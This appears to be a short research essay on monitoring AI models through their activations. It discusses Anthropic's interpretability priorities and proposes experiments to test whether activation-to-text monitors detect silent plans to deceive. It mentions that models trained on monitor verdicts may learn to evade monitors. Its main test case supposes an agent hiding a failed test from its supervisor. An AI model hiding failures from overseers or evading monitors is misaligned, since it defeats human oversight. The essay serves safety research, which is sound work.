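An investigator has more reason to look at a model's activations if the model can plan without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including ways to catch misconduct that a model never puts into words.

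Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that their autoencoders made false claims even about the input text. Catching a false claim that a model intends to deceive someone would need independent evidence of what the model intends. Developers who use a monitor's verdicts in training also risk teaching the model to evade the monitor.

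Cases where a model writes down its plan could provide some of that evidence. Researchers could take the activations from just before the plan first appears in the text, give the monitor only those, and count how often it describes the plan correctly. They would also need comparison cases where an equally capable model had the same incentive to misbehave but didn't, so that the monitor couldn't succeed just by describing the incentive. This would test the monitor only on models that were about to write down their plans, and a model that never does so might represent its plans differently.

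For silent models, the monitor's readings would have to predict behaviour. If the monitor reports that an agent intends to hide a failed test from its supervisor, researchers could rerun the agent from the same point, telling it in some runs that the supervisor has already seen the result. If the agent hides the failure only when the supervisor doesn't already know, and mainly in runs where the monitor reported the intention, the reading has detected something that behaves like a plan to deceive. If it hides the failure just as often when the supervisor already knows, a reflex is the better explanation, even if the monitor's description is convincing.
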